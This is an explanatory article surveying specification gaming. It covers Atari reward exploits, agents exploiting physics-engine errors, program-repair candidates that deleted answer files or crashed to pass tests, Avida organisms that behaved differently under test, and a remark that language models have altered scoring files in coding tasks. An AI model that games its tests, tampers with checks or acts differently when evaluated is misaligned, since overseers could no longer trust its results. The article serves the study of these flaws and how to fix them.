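Many Atari experiments clip every reward to a narrow range, such as −1 to 1. Clipping keeps games with large scores from disrupting training, but it also makes a gem worth 1,000 points count no more than a much smaller prize. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and they think this drew their agents towards large prizes, "sometimes even at the cost of the main game objective". In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the valuable mother ship every time it crossed the screen. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear to kill them for points, but it could not tell when the invincibility ran out.

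Clipping rewards would make an exploit such as the treasure room curse less attractive, but some of the incentive would remain because each gem would still be worth 1 and the supply would still be endless. If finishing a level takes a long time and brings only a few small rewards, collecting gems could still be the better choice. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't train the same agents with clipping, so their results don't show how much difference it would make.

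The length of an episode had a more direct effect. Some researchers end an episode when the agent loses its first life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let it continue until the game was over or 25,000 steps had passed, so that agents could learn strategies that extend over several lives. Luring the enemy off the pyramid is such a strategy. If a fall had ended the episode, the agent would have received points for only one enemy.

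In Pitfall, a game about crossing a jungle, an agent can also benefit from dying. A character that dies reappears at the left of the screen, so if it entered from the right, it skips all the dangers in between. Ecoffet and colleagues allowed this in 2019 by letting Pitfall episodes continue after a death. In Montezuma's Revenge, death only returns the character to a place it has already been. Ending episodes at the first death would not have prevented the treasure room curse, because using it doesn't require dying.

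Saved states probably made the largest difference in Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten difficult stretches on the way to the treasure room and that random play gets through each one once in ten attempts. A program that always starts from the beginning gets through all ten about once in ten billion attempts. A program that saves its state after each stretch needs about ten attempts per stretch, or 100 in all. If one attempt in a thousand from the treasure room then triggers the curse, the program with saved states needs about 1,100 attempts in total, and the program without them needs about ten trillion.

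Real learners fall between these extremes, because a trained policy gets better at the early stretches and does not repeat them at random. Go-Explore could also have returned to a cell by replaying the recorded actions from the start of the game instead of restoring a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues found that restoring the state cut the number of steps they had to simulate at least tenfold.

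After Ecoffet and colleagues announced Go-Explore in 2018, other researchers debated whether its resets to saved states were fair in a benchmark. Ecoffet and colleagues answered that most robot learning takes place in simulators, which can be reset in the same way, and that what matters is whether the final policy works under varying conditions. A search that always resumes from an identical state can find an exploit that depends on exact timing and may fail when the timing changes, as the Q*bert exploit did in most of its evaluation episodes. Because Ecoffet and colleagues removed the cursed routes before they trained a network, their experiment does not show whether a policy could have learned to trigger the curse reliably.

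More recent search methods also depend on resets. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run a group of agents in parallel, 32 of them in some experiments, each making random moves. An agent stops its current run of moves as soon as it earns a reward. The program then picks the surviving agent with the highest total reward as the "winner", and breaks ties by measuring how unfamiliar each agent's situation is. Agents that have died restart from the winner's position, and after several rounds all the others do too.

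In tests on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture, this method needed about a tenth as many steps to explore as standard methods that reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states. But the method picks the winner regardless of how it got its points. If one of the 32 agents triggered a bug that gave more points than ordinary play, it would become the winner, and within a few rounds the whole group would be continuing from the state it had reached.

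## Errors in simulated physics

Learning programs also train in simulated physical worlds, where a physics engine calculates how bodies move and collide. The errors in the Atari games were programmers' mistakes, but a physics engine has errors even without such mistakes, because it replaces continuous motion with a series of small time steps and uses shortcuts to save time. Some of these errors create energy or force from nothing, and a learner rewarded for speed or height can exploit them.

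### How a physics engine works

A physics engine stores the position, velocity and mass of every body. It moves the bodies forward by a short interval, the time step, written Δt and often a hundredth of a second or less. In each step the engine

1. adds up the forces on each body, such as gravity, drag and the pull of motors or muscles;
2. divides by the mass to get the acceleration, and from that calculates a new velocity and position (numerical integration);
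3. checks whether any bodies now overlap (collision detection);
4. pushes overlapping bodies apart, either with a force that grows with the depth of the overlap or by changing their velocities at once.

Lehman and colleagues note that such simulations often run much faster than real time, which lets researchers evaluate far more generations than they could with physical robots. That speed depends on long time steps and simple checks. The resulting errors hardly matter in a film or video game, where the motion only has to look right. In training, a learner tries millions of movements, and any movement that benefits from an error scores higher than it would without the error.

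A foot hitting the floor shows how a simulation can create energy. Suppose a robot's foot weighs 1 kilogram, moves downwards at 1 metre per second and is just touching the floor when a step ends. The foot and floor don't overlap yet, so the engine applies no force from the floor during the next step. If that step lasts 0.01 seconds, the foot ends it 1 centimetre below the surface.

A real foot would have slowed down while pressing into the floor. The simulated foot has sunk 1 centimetre without losing speed, and the engine now pushes back as if the floor were a compressed spring. If the spring has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, it holds ½ × 10,000 × 0.01² = 0.5 joules. The foot still has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy, so the total energy has doubled in one step. With a step of 0.001 seconds, the foot would have sunk only 1 millimetre and the total would have grown by 1 percent. Engines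 usually add damping to absorb such gains, but it may be too weak for an unusual movement.

### Why twitching paid for Sims's swimmers

Some of Sims's swimming creatures moved through the simulated water at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to Sims's initial use of the explicit Euler method, the simplest integration method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each time step. It worked well for ordinary motion, but its errors could build up during fast motion.

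The simplest moving part to analyse is an oscillator, such as a weight that bounces on a spring without friction. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its velocity and ω its frequency in radians per second, so that one full swing takes 2π/ω seconds. An explicit Euler step calculates

x_new = x + v × Δt

v_new = v − ω²x × Δt

For each kilogram of weight, the energy is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). In reality it stays constant. In the simulation, the energy after one step is

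E_new = ½[(v − ω²xΔt)² + ω²(x + vΔt)²] = E × (1 + (ωΔt)²)

Multiplying out the brackets cancels the terms that contain both x and v and leaves only positive terms. The energy therefore rises at every step, wherever the weight is in its swing. The reason is visible on a plot of ωx against v, where the true motion follows a circle. Each Euler step follows a tangent to the circle, so it always ends slightly outside.

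The growth is small in one step, but it compounds. The table shows the result after ten simulated seconds, the length of one of Sims's tests on land.

| Time for one swing | Time step | ωΔt | Number of steps | Energy after ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.1 times the start |
| 0.63 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 0.1 | 1,000 | 21,000 times the start |
| 0.63 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 0.01 | 10,000 | 2.7 times the start |
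| 0.63 seconds | 0.0001 seconds | 0.001 | 100,000 | 1.1 times the start |

With the same time step, the slow oscillator's energy grows by about 10 percent and the fast one's grows about 21,000-fold. Speed is proportional to the square root of energy, so the fast oscillator ends up moving about 145 times as fast as it should.

The oscillator is an illustration, not Sims's model. His creatures had several joints, their muscles drove the motion, and the water drained energy from every moving surface, so their gains must have been far smaller. But the example shows why selection for speed would favour twitching. Over a fixed time, the oscillator's energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(ω²Δt × time), so doubling the frequency quadruples the exponent.

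The twitching parts may have been small because small parts could change direction quickly. In the version of the system that Sims published, a joint's strength depended on the cross-section of the parts it connected, while a part's mass depended on its volume, so a small part was light relative to the force acting on it.

The published version also used a better integration method, which calculated the forces at several points within each step, estimated the error and shortened the step when the error was too large.

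### Collisions that pushed too hard

According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's jumping creatures exploited an error in collision handling that threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. No real animal can do this, because the forces between two parts of a body are equal and opposite, so they cancel out and don't move the body as a whole. Sims also saw creatures that grew paddle-like limbs and travelled by hitting themselves with them, which worked because of a bug in how his simulator conserved momentum.

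In later work, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots made of cells. Their simulator set the time step according to the number of cells. It used finer steps for bodies with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and coarser steps for small bodies to save computing time.

The simulator gave Cheney's robots a longer time step if they had fewer cells, so evolution could change a setting that controlled the accuracy of the simulation. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The engine then pushed the cells upwards to correct the overlap. This happened repeatedly, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. In the foot example, a step ten times as long raised the energy gain from 1 percent to 100 percent.

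Cheney and colleagues raised the minimum size of a robot, changed the calculation of the time step and increased the damping where a robot touched the ground.

In the video game NERO, released in 2005, players train a team of robots while the game is running, and can put up walls to teach them to go round obstacles. During development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine NERO ran on, but don't explain the bug. A robot pressing into a wall may have received a corrective push that pointed slightly upwards, so that repeated wiggling lifted it. The developers closed the loophole, and the robots then learned to walk round the walls.

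Off-the-shelf physics engines have flaws too. Taylor and Massey used one to rebuild Sims's system on ordinary PCs, and in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* (2001) they warned other researchers about the deficiencies and pitfalls of such engines.

### Values nobody expected

A simulator may also go wrong when a learner produces a number far outside the range the simulator's programmers expected. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. An incoming aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good solution stops the aircraft quickly without straining the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

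Feldt thought the problem was hard and expected evolution to need many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Lehman and colleagues explain that some solutions created a force too large for the simulator to store, so the value rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no strain and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have torn a real aircraft apart.

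Some details of this account are unclear. A force of zero would have let the aircraft run off the deck, so the simulator probably calculated the strain separately from the deceleration. Lehman and colleagues also call the error a floating-point overflow, but floating-point numbers, the usual format for decimals, normally become "infinity" when they get too large. Whole numbers can roll over to a much lower value, so the program may have converted the force to a whole number.

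William Punch worked with physicists who hoped to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, something like the hollow "buckyball" molecule. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an algorithm searched for arrangements to which the model assigned the least energy. The algorithm put all the atoms on the same point, which exposed an error in the model at very small distances.

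Lehman and colleagues do not give the formula, but a standard one, the Buckingham potential, shows how a respectable model can fail like this. For two atoms at distance r it gives the energy

E(r) = A × e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

where A, B and C are positive constants. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction, and at normal distances they balance sensibly. As r approaches zero, the first term levels off at A while the second falls without limit. Two atoms that almost coincide therefore seem to have an enormously low energy. A physicist who only calculates with realistic distances will never notice.

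The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed atoms to occupy the same position. Both questions were reasonable, because the model served as both the simulated physics and the fitness function. The physicists changed the model to prevent this overlap. The next search found low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

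### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. The agents could move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and neither team earned a reward. After that, the hiders earned 1 point for each step in which all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point for each step in which any of them was seen. The seekers' reward was the reverse.

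In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, hiders took a wall and kept running across an endless floor. Accounts differ on how often this happened. Dharna and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the hiders would always win. Packt Hub, a technology news site, wrote in its 2019 summary of OpenAI's announcement that hiders learned endless running "in rare cases" when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues take their quotations from the same announcement, so their account may not be new evidence.

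Both could be right if they describe different versions of the environment. Baker and colleagues later trained agents in simplified layouts. When they removed the walls and had only one agent on each side, the hiders again ran away and used boxes as movable shields. With teams of one to three agents and no walls, the agents went on to learn more advanced strategies.

The designers set a 10-point penalty for straying outside a square 18 metres wide. A one-time penalty would not have been enough, because a hider scores 2 points more per step when hidden than when seen, and would recover the 10 points in the first five of the 144 scoring steps. The penalty works if it applies at every step the agent spends outside, because even a hidden agent then loses 9 points a step.

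With the penalty in place, the agents developed the strategies the researchers had hoped for. After about 25 million episodes, hiders built shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb in, and 10 million episodes later hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million episodes in total (about 91 billion steps), the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes.

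A surfing seeker took a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and grabbed it. The seeker then moved to the hiders' shelter, carrying the box along beneath it. Baker and colleagues explain that the action for moving applied a force to the agent even when it wasn't standing on the ground. A person standing on a crate cannot drag it by holding on to it, because the crate pulls back on them just as hard. In the simulation, the force came from outside both the agent and the box, so the two slid together.

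Baker's explanation suggests that box surfing came from the unrealistic movement action OpenAI had designed, and that MuJoCo correctly applied the force it received. Dharna and colleagues describe box surfing as a bug in the physics simulator, but all the code worked as written, so the flaw is closer to a loophole than to an implementation bug.

OpenAI kept box surfing in its published results and presented it as the fifth of six stages of strategy. Baker told Quanta Magazine, in *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, that the team had not expected it to happen, "but it was exciting when it did". The paper's closing discussion, however, lists surfing among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should rule out.

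The hiders learned to counter this within the game by locking every box before building a shelter. Quanta Magazine reports that this happened at 458 million episodes. The defence was only partial, because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

Other exploits depended on how MuJoCo handles contacts. Hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, and it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. According to Packt Hub, seekers found that if they ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, they shot upwards. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues penalised agents for taking objects outside, which would remove the benefit of the first exploit without correcting the contact error. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that agents "quite often" find a way to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

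### A simulator learned from recordings

Some simulators contain no equations of motion. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate a scenario in the video game Doom. One network compressed each screen image into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict what would happen next. Together they formed a learned simulator, called a world model. Ha and Schmidhuber then used an evolution strategy to train a small controller entirely inside the world model.

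The controller got a high score, but Dharna and colleagues report that in the first experiments it had learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all during some episodes. The right movement could even make a fireball disappear as it began to form. These movements don't have the same effect in the real game.

The prediction network had learned only from its training recordings, so its predictions were often wrong in unfamiliar situations. The controller was rewarded for reaching situations where these errors helped it. It also received the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory instead of just the screen. The controller could therefore learn which movements would lead the network to predict no fireballs.

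Errors in a learned world model are harder to repair than the ones in Sims's simulator. The error of an Euler step has a formula, and a programmer can find the line of code that causes it, but a world model has no line of code for fireballs that a programmer could correct. Researchers can record more play in the situations that the controller exploited and retrain the network, but the new network will make errors in other situations.

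### Patches and smaller steps

Most of the researchers in these cases fixed the specific error and reran the experiment. This worked for Sims, whose creatures went on to evolve many realistic ways of moving, but not for Punch's physicists. A patch removes only the error that somebody has noticed, and it may add a new inaccuracy. Extra damping at the ground, as in Cheney's repair, also takes energy out of movements that don't exploit the error.

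A program could look for free energy by comparing the energy a creature used with the energy its muscles supplied. This check would probably have caught the twitching swimmers and the vibrating robots. It would have missed box surfing, where the energy came from an action the agents were allowed to take.

Smaller time steps reduce both integration errors and overlaps, but they are expensive. In the table above, the fast oscillator needs steps a hundred times as short, and therefore about a hundred times as much computing, to bring its energy gain down from 21,000-fold to 10 percent. Changing the formula is much cheaper. If the engine calculates the new velocity first and uses it, instead of the old one, to calculate the new position, then the quantity

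v² + ω²x² − ω²Δt × xv

stays exactly constant. The energy then wobbles slightly instead of growing, as long as ωΔt is below 2.

Very small time steps can also cause rounding errors. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers just below 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart. A creature 900 metres from the origin that crawls at 0.1 metres per second should advance 0.00001 metres in a step of 0.0001 seconds. The computer rounds its new position back to the old one, so the creature never moves. Pilat, Suzuki and Arita demonstrated the effect of rounding in *Dealing with rounding error problems in evolutionary physical simulation* (2012) by simulating the same simple creature from different starting positions, which should make no difference on uniform ground.

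A smaller step or a better formula would not have helped with Feldt's overflow or the force that moved the surfers, because those errors do not depend on the length of the step.

### Noise and randomised physics

Another approach leaves the errors in place and makes them unreliable. Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers, proposed in 1997 that a simulator need not be accurate in every respect. The designer decides which features of the real world the controller should depend on and models those carefully. Everything else in the simulator varies at random from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on any of these varying features does well in some trials and badly in others, so evolution favours controllers that ignore them.

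The amount of noise needed to stop an agent from favouring an exploit depends on how much reward the exploit yields. Suppose a normal gait covers 10 metres, while an exploit covers 100 metres when its timing is right and none when it is wrong. The exploit still has the higher average if its timing is right in more than 10 percent of trials. The Q*bert agent's million-point exploit survived random starting delays because it scored enough when it worked to make up for its many failures.

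Ha and Schmidhuber made their world model's predictions more random to make it harder for the controller to exploit the model's errors. A movement that put out a fireball in one episode might not do so in the next. With too much randomness, though, the controller could no longer learn the task.

Roboticists often randomise the simulated physics by changing masses, friction and motor strength from episode to episode. If the real robot's values lie within the range, a policy that copes with the whole range has a good chance of working on the robot. An exploit that needs one exact value of friction will usually fail. But every randomised version runs on the same code, so an error that doesn't depend on the randomised values is present in all of them.

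In hide-and-seek, varying the environment did not prevent box surfing. Baker and colleagues varied the number of agents, the shapes and positions of the boxes, and the walls. Agents went through all six stages, including box surfing, in every setting with random walls and in none of the settings without walls. The movement action was the same in every episode, and varied layouts gave the agents more reason to learn to use boxes and ramps. Baker and colleagues did not test whether varying the physical constants would have made a difference.

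### Trials on real hardware

A physical robot cannot gain energy from a rounding error, so a hardware trial can show whether an odd movement found in simulation is physically possible. Sumeet Batra and colleagues found a movement worth testing this way while looking for varied gaits in a simulated humanoid robot. They had removed the usual rule that ends an episode when the robot's torso drops too low. Dharna and colleagues report that the robot immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and hardly touching the ground with its feet. The account gives no evidence of a fault in the physics engine, but the simulation alone cannot show whether a real humanoid could move like this.

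Hardware trials are slow, and robots wear out and break, so researchers usually train in simulation and test only the finished policy on hardware. Training on hardware also introduces real-world factors that the designers have not considered. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002, in which an evolutionary algorithm configured a real circuit board by setting its programmable switches. The goal was to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. Bird and Layzell deliberately left out capacitors, which such a circuit normally needs to keep time.

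One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It was working as a radio, using the metal tracks on the board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers in the laboratory. The fitness function sampled the output for only two milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were steady for that long. The function also rewarded any output, even noise, to help evolution get started. The physics was real, so the flaw was in the fitness function. The circuit would probably have stopped working in a room without computers.

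## Faults in the programs that test and score

An environment flaw can lie in the scoring program, as it did with the radio circuit. This program runs tests or measurements on an agent's output and turns the results into a score, and it can fail even when the game or simulated world works correctly.

The score in the boat race measured the wrong thing. In most of the cases below, the researchers chose something sensible to measure, such as how many tests a program passes, but measured it badly. The two kinds of fault overlap, because a weak test is also a poor choice of measure.

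These faults matter most when the agent's output is a program. An Atari agent can only move a joystick, but a program under test often runs on the same computer as the files that determine its score, so it can change those files. Language models have also done this in coding tasks.

### How GenProg repairs software

GenProg is a tool that evolves corrections to faulty programs. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *GenProg*, explain that the user supplies the program and two kinds of tests. The program already passes some of them, which describe behaviour that a repair must preserve. It fails at least one other, which demonstrates the bug. GenProg then works as follows:

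1. Run the tests and record which statements of the program each one executes. Statements that only the failing test executes get a weight of 1, those that a passing test also executes get a small weight such as 0.01, and the rest get 0.
2. Make variants of the program by deleting statements, swapping them, or inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the program. Statements with a higher weight are more likely to change.
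3. Compile each variant and run it on the tests to get its fitness.
4. Keep the fitter variants, combine parts of them, and repeat until a variant passes every test or time runs out.

Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, applied the same idea to assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. They calculated fitness as

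fitness = a × (original passes kept) + b × (original failures now passed)

where b is usually larger than a, because there are usually fewer failing tests. A variant that could not be assembled scored 0.

GenProg repairs a program using only statements already in it, on the assumption that a program with a mistake in one place often handles a similar situation correctly in another. For example, an attacker could crash or take control of nullhttpd, a small web server, by sending a POST request (a request that sends data to the server) with a negative data length. Another part of the server already checked the length, and GenProg copied that check to the place where it was missing.

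Le Goues and colleagues tried GenProg on 16 programs, and on average 77 percent of trials produced a repair, meaning a variant that passes all the tests. Smith, Barr and colleagues point out that judging a patch by the tests used to produce it cannot distinguish a correct patch from one that breaks something the tests don't cover. Le Goues and colleagues also tried some repairs on other inputs, and their preliminary results suggested that these repairs fixed the defect and kept the required functions.

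### Tests that an empty program passes

*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's developers, lists several unwanted repairs. In an early one, GenProg stopped an attack on the web server nullhttpd by removing the server's ability to handle any POST requests. The server came with five tests, for functions such as fetching a page, but they evidently did not check that legitimate POST requests still worked. After somebody added a sixth test, GenProg found a good repair.

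MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the output y₁, y₂, …, yₙ was in order:

y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ

The tests for a sorting program were meant to check that it returned the numbers it had received, in order, but they checked only that the output was in order. GenProg, an evolutionary program-repair tool, changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order. A program that always returned 1, 2, 3 would have passed too.

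Weimer reports that more tests led to a better repair. The new tests must have examined the contents of the list, for instance by checking that each number appeared as often in the output as in the input, because an empty list would pass any number of tests like the original. The original test worked as written, so its acceptance of an empty list was a scoring loophole.

Weimer recommends asking of any test whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes can pass it. An empty program can pass a test that only checks that the output doesn't contain a certain bad string, or one that only requires the program to finish within ten seconds.

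Some tests were faulty before GenProg used them. One was meant to check that a program's randomly generated identifier started with 999, but a typing error made it check for 9996. If the next digit is random, a correct program passes this test about one time in ten, and so does any broken program that still generates identifiers. Schulte and colleagues had 40 candidates in a generation. If all 40 were broken in this way, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5 percent.

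### The deleted answer files

Other tests compared a candidate's output with a file of correct answers. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although the researchers could see that the programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and without them the test gave that candidate and all its peers perfect scores.

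The test checked that the comparison found no difference, and its programmers had assumed that there would always be something to compare. On Unix systems, for example, a common way to count the differences between two files is to count the lines that the command "diff" prints. If one file is missing, "diff" sends an error message to a separate channel and prints no differences, so a script that counts only the printed lines gets zero, the same as for a perfect match. Treating a missing file as a match in this way would be an implementation bug.

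Weimer describes the exploit slightly differently, as deleting the trusted output and then printing nothing. This suggests that the test treated a missing file as empty, so only an empty output matched it. If so, a candidate that printed something would not have received a perfect score, but Lehman and colleagues say that all the peers received one.

The deletion gave the candidate no advantage over peers tested after it, since they all had the same score. One candidate deleting files once was therefore enough for the exploit to affect the whole population, even if selection did not favour deleting files.

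Lehman and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Schulte and colleagues for this story, but the story does not appear in that paper. Weimer's talk confirms the deletion, while the accounts of the sudden perfect scores and the effect on the peers come from recollections in Lehman and colleagues' collection. The 2010 paper does show how such an accident could happen. Nothing in the method prevented a mutated program from executing arbitrary code, so Schulte and colleagues ran the candidates in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protects the real one but not answer files stored inside the virtual machine. They also left out two programs because the test setup did not isolate badly behaved variants well enough.

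Neither account describes the specific fix. Lehman and colleagues say only that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually worked in all the GenProg cases. In this case, the researchers could have kept the answers where candidate programs could not write to them, and treated a missing file as a failed test.

### Crashes that counted as passes, and programs that slept

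In another case, GenProg produced programs that always crashed, and the scoring program recorded each crash as a pass. Weimer attributes this to a mismatch between the PHP programming language's test software and the code that connected it to GenProg. When a program ends, Unix reports a status number. If the program ended normally, the number is 256 times its exit code, which is 0 for success. If it crashed, the number is below 256 and identifies the kind of crash.

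Dividing the status by 256 and dropping the remainder would be enough to cause this fault, though Weimer does not give the exact error. An ordinary failure with exit code 1 has status 256, which becomes 1 and counts as a failure. A crash caused by an illegal memory access has status 11, or 139 if the system also saves a copy of the program's memory. Both become 0, which means success. Checking for a crash before reading the exit code fixes the error.

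GenProg's developers limited the processor time each candidate program could use, to stop programs that ran endlessly. Some candidates then slept forever, which used almost no processor time, so they never reached the limit.

Lehman and colleagues present sleeping as an exploit of the fitness function. Weimer lists it among containment problems, along with programs that used so much memory that Linux sometimes shut down GenProg itself, and programs that sent so many emails that Amazon's cloud service warned the team about spam. Sleeping would not help a candidate pass a test that required correct output, so it may have been more of a nuisance than a way to score well. A limit on elapsed time would catch it. Schulte and colleagues set an eight-second limit because the tools that assembled the mutated code often stalled.

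### A test environment with fixed inputs

Sometimes the scoring code works correctly but the experimental procedure leaks information. Charles Ofria encountered this in Avida, a platform for evolving self-copying programs called digital organisms. Avida supplies the organisms with numbers, and an organism that performs logical operations on those numbers runs faster and therefore replicates faster.

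According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria was studying evolution at high mutation rates. He wanted to separate the benefit of performing these tasks from the benefit of being robust to harmful mutations, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

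Replication rates stayed constant at first but later rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers.

The procedure made this response valuable. A mutant survived the test if

r_test ≤ r_parent

but its number of descendants depended on r_main, its replication rate in the main environment. Ofria had assumed that the two rates would be the same. Because the test numbers were fixed, a mutation could lower r_test without lowering r_main, and later improvements in r_main then passed the test as well.

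His first fix was to draw the test numbers from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the tasks only some of the time. For example, an organism could perform a task only when one of its numbers was odd. If it performed the task half the time, it had a 50 percent chance of appearing slow in the test.

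The system tested only new mutants, so exact copies of a survivor inherited the habit without being tested. Suppose the habit raises the average replication rate by 20 percent per generation. The test halves the number of such mutants once, and four generations of exact copying make up for that loss, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

Ofria's final fix was to track replication rates along each line of descent and remove, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms no longer had a separate test to respond to.

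Two earlier magazine articles describe the organisms' response differently. Discover (2005), which interviewed Ofria, reported that the organisms stopped processing numbers, which he called playing dead. Ellefsen and Clune (2015) wrote that the organisms gave wrong answers to the test's logic problems. All three responses would have worked, because the system deleted only mutants that were faster than their parents. Neither article mentions the later fixes, so the evidence for them comes from Lehman and colleagues' collection, which Ofria co-authored.

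### Food and poison in strict alternation

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied why neural networks lose an old skill when they learn a new one. They evolved networks that had to learn which foods were safe. Eight inputs showed which item was present, four for summer foods and four for winter foods. Two more inputs signalled reward after the network ate food and punishment after it ate poison. A single output determined whether the network ate the item.

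Each lifetime lasted three years, and each year had a five-day summer and a five-day winter. Every day the network encountered all four of that season's food items, two nutritious and two poisonous. The researchers assigned these roles at random so that networks could not evolve with the answers built in.

Lehman and colleagues report that the experiment originally presented food and poison in strict alternation. Networks evolved that scored well with almost no connections. They ignored most of their input and used the last reward to predict the next item. For example, a network could skip an item after a reward and otherwise eat. It would make no mistakes if the first item was food, and only one if the first item was poison.

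Over a lifetime of the published length, a network makes 3 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 120 choices, so this rule gets at least 119 right. A network that learned by trying each new item once would eat four poisonous items, two per season, and get at most 116 right. The shortcut was simpler than learning and scored higher.

The researchers fixed this by randomising the order, and the published paper describes the random version. The account of the alternating version comes from Lehman and colleagues' collection, which all three researchers co-authored.

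### A move that crashed the opponents

Risto Miikkulainen's 1997 graduate course on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin ended in a tournament in which the students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most entries searched through possible moves, but one was an evolved neural network. It encoded its moves with exponential units, which let it choose coordinates over a very wide range.

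Lehman and colleagues report that the network evolved to start with an extremely distant move. This won many games because the other programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

Even a small input to an exponential unit could require a board too large for an opponent's memory. In an invented example, the opponent has 32 megabytes of memory and stores the board as a square grid with one byte per position. An input of 9 produces e⁹, or about 8,100, and a grid with sides of that length needs about 66 megabytes.

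The rule that a crashed program loses was reasonable, and the bug was in the opponents. But the network's score depended on beating those opponents, so the bug affected the score too. A win was meant to show skill at the game, and here it showed only that the other program had run out of memory. Lehman and colleagues, the only source cited here for the episode, do not say which opponents the network played while it was evolving, and they mention no repair. An opponent that stored a list of occupied squares instead of a whole grid would have needed no more memory for a distant move than for a nearby one.

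## How the flaws came to light and who already knew of them

Researchers were usually surprised when a learning program exploited a flaw, but others had sometimes known about it for years. Players had written about some of the bugs, and designers could have predicted several other exploits by asking one more question about their task.

### Four degrees of prior knowledge

The blinking platforms in Q*bert are the flaw most likely to have been unknown to everyone. Lehman and colleagues call the bug previously unknown, even though people had played the game for decades. This is hard to prove, because a player who saw the platforms blink in the 1980s may never have told anyone. The other Q*bert exploit, luring an enemy off the pyramid, "turned out to be a known bug", so the researchers apparently learned only afterwards that others had already found it.

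Players or software users already knew about some flaws that were new to the researchers. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an online list of hidden features in Atari games as their source for the treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge, so a search for the game's known oddities could have found it. The bug that let robots walk up walls in NERO was "little-known", which suggests that some users of the Torque engine had encountered it before.

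People knew of other flaws in principle but thought they were harmless. Textbooks on numerical methods explain that coarse time steps cause errors, and Sims's simple integration method worked well for typical motion. The simulator that Cheney and colleagues used shortened its time step for some bodies, so its programmers knew about the danger, but they had not considered that evolution could produce bodies that received a long time step.

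The last group consists of flaws that anyone could have foreseen. In the StarCraft II battle tasks, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which some units can regrow. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents learned to let these shields recover and then damage them again, instead of killing the enemy. The designers could have foreseen this by asking whether lost shield points could come back.

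Peter Whidden rewarded his Pokémon Red agent for reaching screens that looked different from those it had already seen, to make it explore. Instead, it stayed in the starting town beside animated water and flowers, which kept producing new screens. Researchers already knew this trap as the "noisy TV" problem. Whidden fixed it by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

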